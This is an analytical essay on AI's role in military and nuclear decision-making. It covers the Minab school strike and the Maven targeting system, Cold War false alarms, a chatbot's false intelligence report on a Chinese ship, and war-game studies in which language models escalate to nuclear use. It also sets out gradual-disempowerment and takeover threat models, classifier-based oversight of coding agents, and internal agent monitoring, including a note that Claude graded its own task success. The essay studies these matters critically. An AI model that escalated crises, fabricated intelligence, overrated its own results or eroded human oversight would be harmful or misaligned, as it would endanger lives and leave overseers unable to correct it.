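### What the Pentagon has confirmed

The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. On 19 May, Cooper told a House committee that his staff had examined 39 reported incidents and that only Minab matched an American strike, according to Anadolu's *US lawmakers press CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*. He declined to say more while the investigation continued. About six weeks later, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

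| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An American strike hit the school | Cooper's testimony, plus video and fragments of Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States is known to have in this war |
| The military used AI tools, and people made the final decisions | Cooper's public statement about the campaign as a whole |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten to one | Cooper's testimony to senators |
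| The site had visible signs of civilian use for years | Satellite images and the school's own website |
| An analyst's 2019 finding never reached the planners | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
| Maven first proposed the target | No public evidence |

The third row comes from iDNES.cz's *Úder na školu v Íránu byl jediný incident s civilními oběťmi*, a Czech report of the Senate hearing. Cooper also called the case unusually complex because the school was "on an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base", but Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* that archived copies of the school's website place it next to the Guard's compound.

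By mid-October 2026 the investigation was still unpublished. Investigators had reportedly submitted it in April, according to a July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, and bills in both houses of Congress that would force its release. The Pentagon admitted responsibility for the Kabul strike and gave details within a month. The Kabul review reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. The same information about Minab would show whether any analyst opened a recent image, how long analysts had for each target, and what they thought Maven had checked.

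We also don't know how common such errors were. Cooper told senators on 14 May that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school* (Hernandez, 2026). These figures don't give an error rate, because he also said the Pentagon had not investigated a New York Times report of damage to 22 schools. Five days later he said his staff had gone through the newspaper's list of 39 incidents. Even a careful review could have missed cases in that time. Weapons experts blame an American missile for 21 deaths at a sports hall in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab attack, but the Pentagon denies responsibility.

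### More AI checking

The main known change to Central Command's targeting since Minab has been more automated checking. Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. Central Command also held a symposium on civilian harm in October, and Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve its protection of civilians. The command has not published how the new checks work or how many errors they catch.

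Suppose the new functions flag 80% of outdated entries, as the reviewers in the earlier example had assumed, and also flag 10% of the sound ones. In a list of 1,000 targets with 20 outdated entries, they would flag 16 outdated entries and 98 sound ones. Reviewing these 114 targets for half an hour each would take 57 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full list. This would be a large improvement if the alternative is a hurried review of the full list. But 4 outdated entries would remain among the 886 unflagged targets, and reviewers would have even less reason to check those.

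The benefit also depends on which sources the software compares. If it checks only the official database, it will find contradictions within the database but may accept a wrong entry that is consistent with the rest. Comparing the database with public maps, as targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times, would add a separate source and could have identified the school. Maps also contain mistakes, and an enemy could label a missile depot as a clinic, so a person would still have to investigate any mismatch.

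### Early use of Maven in Somalia

A longer record could show whether AI changes how often strikes kill civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published with The Intercept in November, compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the American military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there. It reports that harm increased and that there is no evidence the software reduced it.

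A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the Maven software caused the increase in civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Suppose the military went from 20 strikes a year to 40, and one strike in ten killed a civilian in both years. The number of strikes that killed civilians would double from 2 to 4 even if the software had no effect. If the software had lowered the rate to 7.5%, the number would still rise from 2 to 3. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it.

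Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a person still had to judge whether the people inside were a threat. With better detection, commanders have more of these judgements to make, often in the middle of a battle.

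### Tempo, bad data, staffing and automation bias

The clearest cause of the Minab strike was the incorrect target entry. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the list if they had identified it as a school. The mistake could have happened without AI, and American forces had made similar ones before. In 2015, a gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after the strike team mistook it for a Taliban target. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. A military with records like these should expect some errors in any long target list.

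The other three factors affect whether somebody catches such an error in time. Suppose a wrong entry faces three independent checks. A review of the underlying intelligence and a fresh look at satellite images each catch it half the time, and a civilian-harm team catches it 70% of the time. If the first two checks are rushed, each catches it only 20% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that the wrong entry gets through |
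|---|---|
| All three checks, with enough time | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5% |
| No civilian-harm team | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| Haste | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 19% |
| Haste and no civilian-harm team | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |

Removing the team adds 17.5 percentage points on its own, and haste on its own adds about 12. Together they add 56.5, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects, because each removes protection against the other. So it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame.

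More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the official record. The 2019 finding had gone unused for more than six years, with no time pressure for most of that period. The military has an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. If it did and the entry still passed, time pressure was probably a smaller part of the problem than the quality of the vetting.

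The staffing problem also began before Hegseth's cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon project that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. New civilian-harm specialists would add a check from outside the targeting staff, but they would not replace the experienced analysts who should have kept the list accurate.

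Automation bias is the hardest of the four to establish. A reviewer who trusts Maven and a reviewer who has no time both approve the target without checking it, so investigators can't tell the reason from the approval alone. They could compare how often the same reviewers opened the underlying images on quiet and busy days, and with and without Maven. Without such a comparison, the case for automation bias rests on what unnamed officials say their colleagues expected. The reason also affects the remedy, because another hour would help reviewers who were rushed but do little for those who believed the software had already checked the target.

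## Escalation by error in nuclear and military crises

The wrong entry in the American target list led to more than 150 deaths at Minab. A false signal could lead to millions if it convinced a nuclear-armed state that it was under attack, or drew its forces into a fight with another nuclear power. Such an escalation is the most direct route from an uncaught error to catastrophe, because the harm could follow within minutes or days and nobody could reverse it.

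### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, where computers analysed data from satellites monitoring American missile fields. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how a siren sounded shortly after midnight and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computers rated the detection highly reliable. Four more apparent launches followed, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

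The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have known that, but he had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground-based radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He phoned his commanders and reported a false alarm.

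Some invented numbers illustrate how much the small number of missiles mattered. Suppose that a million nights as tense as that night would bring 100 real attacks and 2,000 false alarms. Given only an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 5%. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. That leaves 1 real attack and 1,000 false alarms, so the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.1%.

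A rating of how clearly the satellites had seen a flash could not take into account the number of missiles. A programmer could have added a rule about that number, but only if she had thought of it beforehand. Such a rule could also have dismissed a real attack. Soviet leaders feared a small surprise strike on their command centres, and five missiles could have been the first of many.

### Did Petrov save the world?

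Popular accounts, including the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, credit Petrov with preventing a mistaken retaliation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disagrees, and told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button" based on that information.

Petrov's job was to monitor data, and he was several levels below anyone who could order a launch. Alerts went automatically to the air defence forces, the general staff and the national leadership, and each had procedures for verifying them, since false alarms were fairly common. The leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. According to Podvig, they would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

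If the alert moved up automatically, Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert them, whereas Korducki writes that he phoned them to say the alarm was false. On her account, he had no veto, but he gave them an expert's reason to disbelieve the computer.

The last step Podvig describes is the most reassuring, because reflected sunlight can't produce a nuclear explosion. But frightened leaders might have abandoned the procedure. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and officials on both sides feared war. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had two apparent confirmations, the computer's and his, both based on data from the same satellites. He probably reduced a small risk of nuclear war, which is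 a considerable achievement, but there is no good evidence that war was otherwise likely.

### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

Scott Sagan, whose history of American nuclear weapons supported Perrow's theory of accidents, also examined two American false alarms. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data meant for an exercise had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within about six minutes, officers had contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected a missile.

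On 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing erratically, different command posts saw different figures, and the sensors showed no missiles. A faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar had caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that its lines were working. These had the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The same thing happened three days later.

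Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have helped in 1979, because the screens showed the kind of attack he had learned to expect. In all three cases, people could compare the warning with data that had not passed through the faulty component. Officers using an AI model that combined satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment could make that comparison only if they could still see each source separately.

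A second sensor doesn't always help. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes. The rocket was real, so another radar would have confirmed it, but it carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

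### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

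The first two columns of the table follow CNN's account. The third is inference.

| Step | Who or what did it | What might have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the cargo | A chatbot, at the analyst's request | Checking the answer against the ship's manifest |
| Write the report | The analyst, with AI | Tracing each claim to its source |
| Plan to intercept the ship | Officers who relied on the report | Asking the analyst for the evidence |
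| Prepare to board it | Troops and aircrews | Very little, since they had orders and no manifest |
| Re-examine the report | Officials, just before the operation | Going back to the underlying intelligence, which they did |

Every decision after the chatbot's answer had a human in the loop. People sent out the report, planned the operation, launched aircraft and then called off the operation. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer would know to be careful, but a report in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has checked the sources. Wide circulation could then make one unsupported claim seem like common knowledge.

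The entire account rests on unnamed sources. Four told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage in which one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two remarks to different people, which makes them look better supported than they are. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

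It also isn't clear how the officials found the error. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while Keating writes that the CNN report doesn't explain it. If the evidence is routinely checked before any boarding, the safeguard worked, although late. If someone just happened to be curious, the next false report might get through.

There was probably time to check sooner. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, while a cargo ship covers perhaps 600 kilometres in a day. Delaying the operation for an afternoon would have risked losing the best place to intercept the ship, which is much less serious than losing a war.

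Even an accurate chatbot can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1 of 10,000 ships carries nuclear weapons parts, and a chatbot flags that ship but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 11 ships, and about 10 of those would be false alarms. A smaller share of the flags would be false if analysts asked only about ships they already had good reason to suspect.

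It is harder to judge how close this came to war. In 1993, American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found no such chemicals. No chatbot was involved in the mistake, which caused lasting anger in China but no fighting. An armed boarding without China's consent would have been more dangerous, especially during another war, but it could still have ended in a diplomatic protest.

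Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a programme on war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is likely but unproven, because the analyst might have passed on a human colleague's mistake just as readily.

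According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials described pressure to produce intelligence faster. Different parts of the government also use different tools, and no single standard exists for verifying their output. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing the military's use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. A fully staffed office might have written a common standard, but it would not have read individual reports.

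### The flash crash and the "flash war"

With the Chinese ship, people had hours to find the mistake. If two opposing automated systems react to each other, a mistake could grow before anyone reads the first alert.

Something similar happened on American stock markets on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' report, an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

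The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day at its lowest point, and it recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Prosecutors later blamed a London trader's fake orders for part of the fall, so the regulators' account is incomplete. But it shows how programs that each follow their instructions can together cause a crash that nobody intended.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warns in *Army of None* (2018) that such weapons could interact in unexpected ways and escalate a crisis faster than people can intervene. He calls this a "flash war", the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash. For example, a drone boat might mistake a sudden turn by an enemy vessel for an attack and fire, and the enemy's automated defences might return fire at the boat and the ships behind it.

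Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If each side answers an attack with one 1.5 times as large, a round of one response from each side multiplies the size of the attack by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. After five rounds, the attack is about 58 times its original size. If each response takes one second, this takes ten seconds. If one side limits its responses to 0.4 times what it suffers while the other still responds at 1.5 times, each round multiplies the attack by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the fighting dies out.

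One side can therefore stop the escalation alone, but if it fired the first shot by mistake, it would suffer 3.75 units of damage in total and inflict only 2.5. A commander who expects a deliberate attack may not accept that ratio.

Military escalation differs from a market crash in ways that matter for safety. The flash crash stopped after the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Opposing armies have no common authority that can halt both sides, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. But shares change hands in microseconds, while ships and missiles take time to move, and ships eventually run out of ammunition. A commander therefore has more time to stop a naval battle than a trader has to stop a crash, provided she can still communicate with her own weapons.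 Cyberattacks have fewer physical limits, so they resemble markets more closely.

No flash war is known to have happened, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely one is. The possibility is still a good reason for each side to limit what its weapons may do without approval.

### Automating retaliation on purpose

A state might also remove people from the decision to retaliate so that nobody can back down. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that deterrence depends partly on being able to restrict one's own future choices. If a country threatens to destroy any state that attacks it with nuclear weapons, an attacker may doubt that the country's surviving leaders would retaliate, since doing so would not bring back their cities. A machine that automatically retaliates removes that doubt.

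Deterrence can work even when retaliation is uncertain. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if there is no retaliation and loses 1,000 if there is. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. If the target country has missile submarines hidden at sea, the chance should be well above that. Automating retaliation adds much more to deterrence if the attacker believes it can kill the country's leaders and cut their communications before they give any order.

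Soviet leaders feared that a first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, and by 1985 the Soviet Union had a system to deal with this, called Perimeter and nicknamed the Dead Hand. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, the leaders would switch it on in a crisis. A few officers in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the leadership and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions. If both had happened, the officers could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a fully automatic version, but in Hoffman's account the launch still depended on the officers. Others have described Perimeter as more automatic, and Russia has not published how it works.

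Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether a warning is false. This is a serious argument, because Perimeter would have reduced the pressure to act on an alarm like Petrov's. It also explains why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, which seems odd because a threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Perimeter could still reassure the Soviet leaders who knew it existed.

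The officers in the bunker were the last protection against a false signal. Requiring evidence of explosions would prevent a launch triggered by reflected sunlight or a faulty chip, but perhaps not one triggered by a nuclear accident that also cut communications. Removing the officers would make retaliation slightly more certain. If that lowered the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 0.02% to 0.01% but added a 0.05% chance of a mistaken launch, the country's yearly risk of nuclear war would triple, from 0.02% to 0.06%.

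Automation still has supporters. In 2019, the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond, and that the United States needed its own dead hand. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control.

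### War games with language models

Researchers have tested whether language models recommend escalation in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early study using models that are now obsolete. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, sometimes in sudden jumps, and a few games included nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most prone to such strikes.

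Payne's study used three newer models, GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google). Each played the leader of a nuclear superpower in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, without numbers ranking their severity. Both sides chose at the same time, and each publicly announced an intention that could differ from what it secretly did.

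Payne also built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident. The opponent then had to decide whether an apparent attack was deliberate, a position similar to Petrov's.

None of the three models ever surrendered or gave way, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises the results as showing that all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare, however.

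Deadlines seemed to change the outcome sharply:

| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

Payne reports that one model that appeared passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. If this holds more generally, testing an AI adviser only without that pressure could miss its most dangerous advice. But Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other only six times, three with a deadline and three without, and the scenarios also differed in what was at stake, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

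A more basic objection is that simulated play doesn't show what a deployed system would do. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, so a model that backed down could expect to lose. Such models also train on text about war games and thrillers, which contains far more nuclear exchanges than history does. A military would give its system different instructions, and an official would read the advice before anyone acted on it. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

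Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depended heavily on changes in the scenario. This comparison is a better basis for concern, although the models are old and the experts were also responding to a simulation.

Small changes to a test may also change its results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne ran every simulation in English, and asks whether cultural associations in other languages could make a model more restrained; its full title suggests trying Japanese. If a model's advice changes with the language of the question, a single escalation score is weak evidence of how it would behave in an actual command centre. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing beyond escalation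 to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The games also test for only part of the danger. They measure what a model recommends when it is given the facts of the crisis, but the chatbot in the ship case got a fact wrong. A model that showed perfect restraint in Payne's tournament could still have misidentified the cargo, and the people who read its report would have escalated the crisis themselves.

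### The 2024 statement by the United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections. Still, neither government can now openly give a machine authority to launch without contradicting its own leader's commitment, and officials who oppose such a plan can cite the statement.

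The commitment covers only the last step of the decision hierarchy, not the software that detects missiles, summarises intelligence or recommends a response. A president who had six minutes to act on a false AI assessment would still count as being in control. The commitment also does not cover conventional forces, so it would not have applied to the operation against the Chinese ship until somebody considered using a nuclear weapon, even if troops had boarded and the two navies had started shooting.

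A system like Perimeter, in which officers in a bunker can decide only whether to send an order their leaders authorised in advance, might also comply. Russia, which inherited Perimeter and has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, did not join the statement.

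## AI agents and the gradual transfer of authority

People can hand authority to machines over years, through many delegations that each work well, until they can no longer correct the system as a whole. A benefits office might first let software choose which claims to investigate. Two years later, it might let a second program answer appeals because the program is faster and more consistent than the staff. A third program might then study the appeals and draft changes to the rules. Claimants get quicker decisions each time. But the director who signs the new rules now knows only what the three programs report about claimants, so she may have no way to find out if the office has begun to treat some of them unfairly.

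### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow failure of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems are better at pursuing goals that people can measure than those they can't. For example, a police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, but reports also fall when victims give up on the police. People would notice the early mismatches and improve the measures. Christiano worries that the systems would eventually manage a world too complicated for people to notice such mismatches, and that human reasoning would lose its influence over where society goes. The essay's second half describes a faster failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence and many of them fail together during a crisis.

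Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) extends the problem from single systems to the economy. In his "production web" scenario, companies that automate their management as well as their labour outcompete those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast and in ways too complex for regulators to follow. Together they end up using resources that people need to survive. Stopping one company would change little, because a competitor would take its place.

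*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. It has roughly six premises:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and suing, and partly because they can't run without people's work.
2. AI will become able to do most of that work more cheaply, and competition will push institutions to use it.
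3. An institution that needs fewer people has less reason to serve them.
4. Institutions also pursue things that people don't want for their own sake, such as market share, and AI will make them better at it.
5. Losses spread from one area to another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying and media, which weakens voters too.
6. Eventually people lack the income, knowledge and bargaining power to reverse the change.

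None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. The third premise is the most original. A general strike threatens 60% of a government's revenue if that share comes from taxes on wages, but only 5% if taxes on a few AI companies have replaced most of the wage taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and many countries now adopting AI have them too.

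### Formal power, reversal and reliability

Owners, voters and courts would keep their formal powers throughout. Shareholders could still dismiss an AI manager, and a parliament could still ban one. Niu responds with a case from Tang dynasty China, where emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They rarely needed to forge anything, because an emperor with limited time acted on whatever reached him first. The emperors still had the final say, but the eunuchs' office became more powerful than the chancellor.

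The analogy is a good argument that a right to decide is not enough, but it is weaker as a prediction, because the emperor had no record of the reports he didn't see. A modern office can log what its software retrieved and left out, and can run another developer's system on the same files. Formal power keeps its value if somebody pays for these checks and reads the results. Owners might also stay in control while everyone else loses influence. That would be a concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity, though the effect on most people would be much the same.

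Institutions can also change course, as the Australian government did when it abandoned Robodebt's method after about three years. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how people would lose each of these.

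Rising costs are one possible explanation. Suppose a benefits office could prevent harm worth 12 by going back to human review, but the cost of going back starts at 5 in the first year and rises by 5 each year as staff leave or lose their skills. Going back is worthwhile in the first two years, when it costs 5 or 10, but not from the third year on, when it costs 15 or more. If nobody discovers the harm until the fourth year, the office will keep the software even if everyone agrees that adopting it was a mistake. Detecting harm quickly therefore matters as much as having the legal right to reverse the decision.

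A third objection is that competition rewards reliability as well as speed. If a bank's software loses customers' money, customers leave and insurers charge the bank more. This answers worries about careless errors well, but it does little to answer worries about gradual disempowerment. In that scenario, institutions hand over authority precisely because the systems are reliable, and Critch's automated companies might make excellent products.

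Kulveit and colleagues describe a believable mechanism, but the second and sixth premises are forecasts, and nobody yet has evidence that a whole society has lost the ability to take authority back. The start of the process is easier to observe because coding agents leave records of what their users let them do.

### Fewer approvals, and what replaces them

By mid-2026, users of Claude Code approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode, the user no longer checks each action. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, does so instead. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the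 user for permission.

In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) gives Anthropic's reason for the change, the familiar argument that a person who approves every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also claims that the change makes users safer, and it paid for an experiment to test this.

In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through, the text of one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's. It reports five of the numbers in the table below, and the rest follow by subtraction.

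| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6% and the classifier's was 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. They refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check was most needed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

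People at work may do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and little reason to study each command in a practice environment. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier works better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the harmful commands still got through and asks for independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

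Other figures suggest that users were still attentive, but more to plans than to single actions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which draws on about 400,000 sessions, finds a similar division of labour, in which people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. A user can compare a whole plan with her own intentions in one review, whereas approving a hundred commands separately interrupts her a hundred times. In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking less often might therefore make each review more effective, although even a 17% refusal rate is poor.

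Experienced users' habits fit this explanation. They turn approval off more often than newcomers but also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. But a turn can contain one action or hundreds. If newcomers' turns averaged 10 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 30, experienced users would interrupt less often per action (once per 333 actions, compared with once per 200 for newcomers). Anthropic does not publish interruptions per action, which would show whether this is the case.

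Anthropic's figures for its own staff can also be read in two ways. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the work improved, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so errors that neither it nor the staff noticed would count as successes.

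Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the classification sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The gap may exist because complex tasks have more steps to approve, or because more experienced users attempt them. Even so, people are least involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though this doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong.

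### Claude "leads" 26% of the research

Developers now also delegate the work of building AI to AI systems. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and The Decoder reports that human code review had become the company's new bottleneck. If people lose track of how an AI system is built, everyone who deploys it inherits the problem.

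In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude has not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

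The company's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might overrate its contribution or miss guidance that staff gave in conversation. Small rating errors can't explain an increase from under 1% to 26%, but the exact share deserves little trust. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that almost all evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release. However, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'.

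Human supervision can involve very different amounts of attention. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out. Over the month, it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reached a person.

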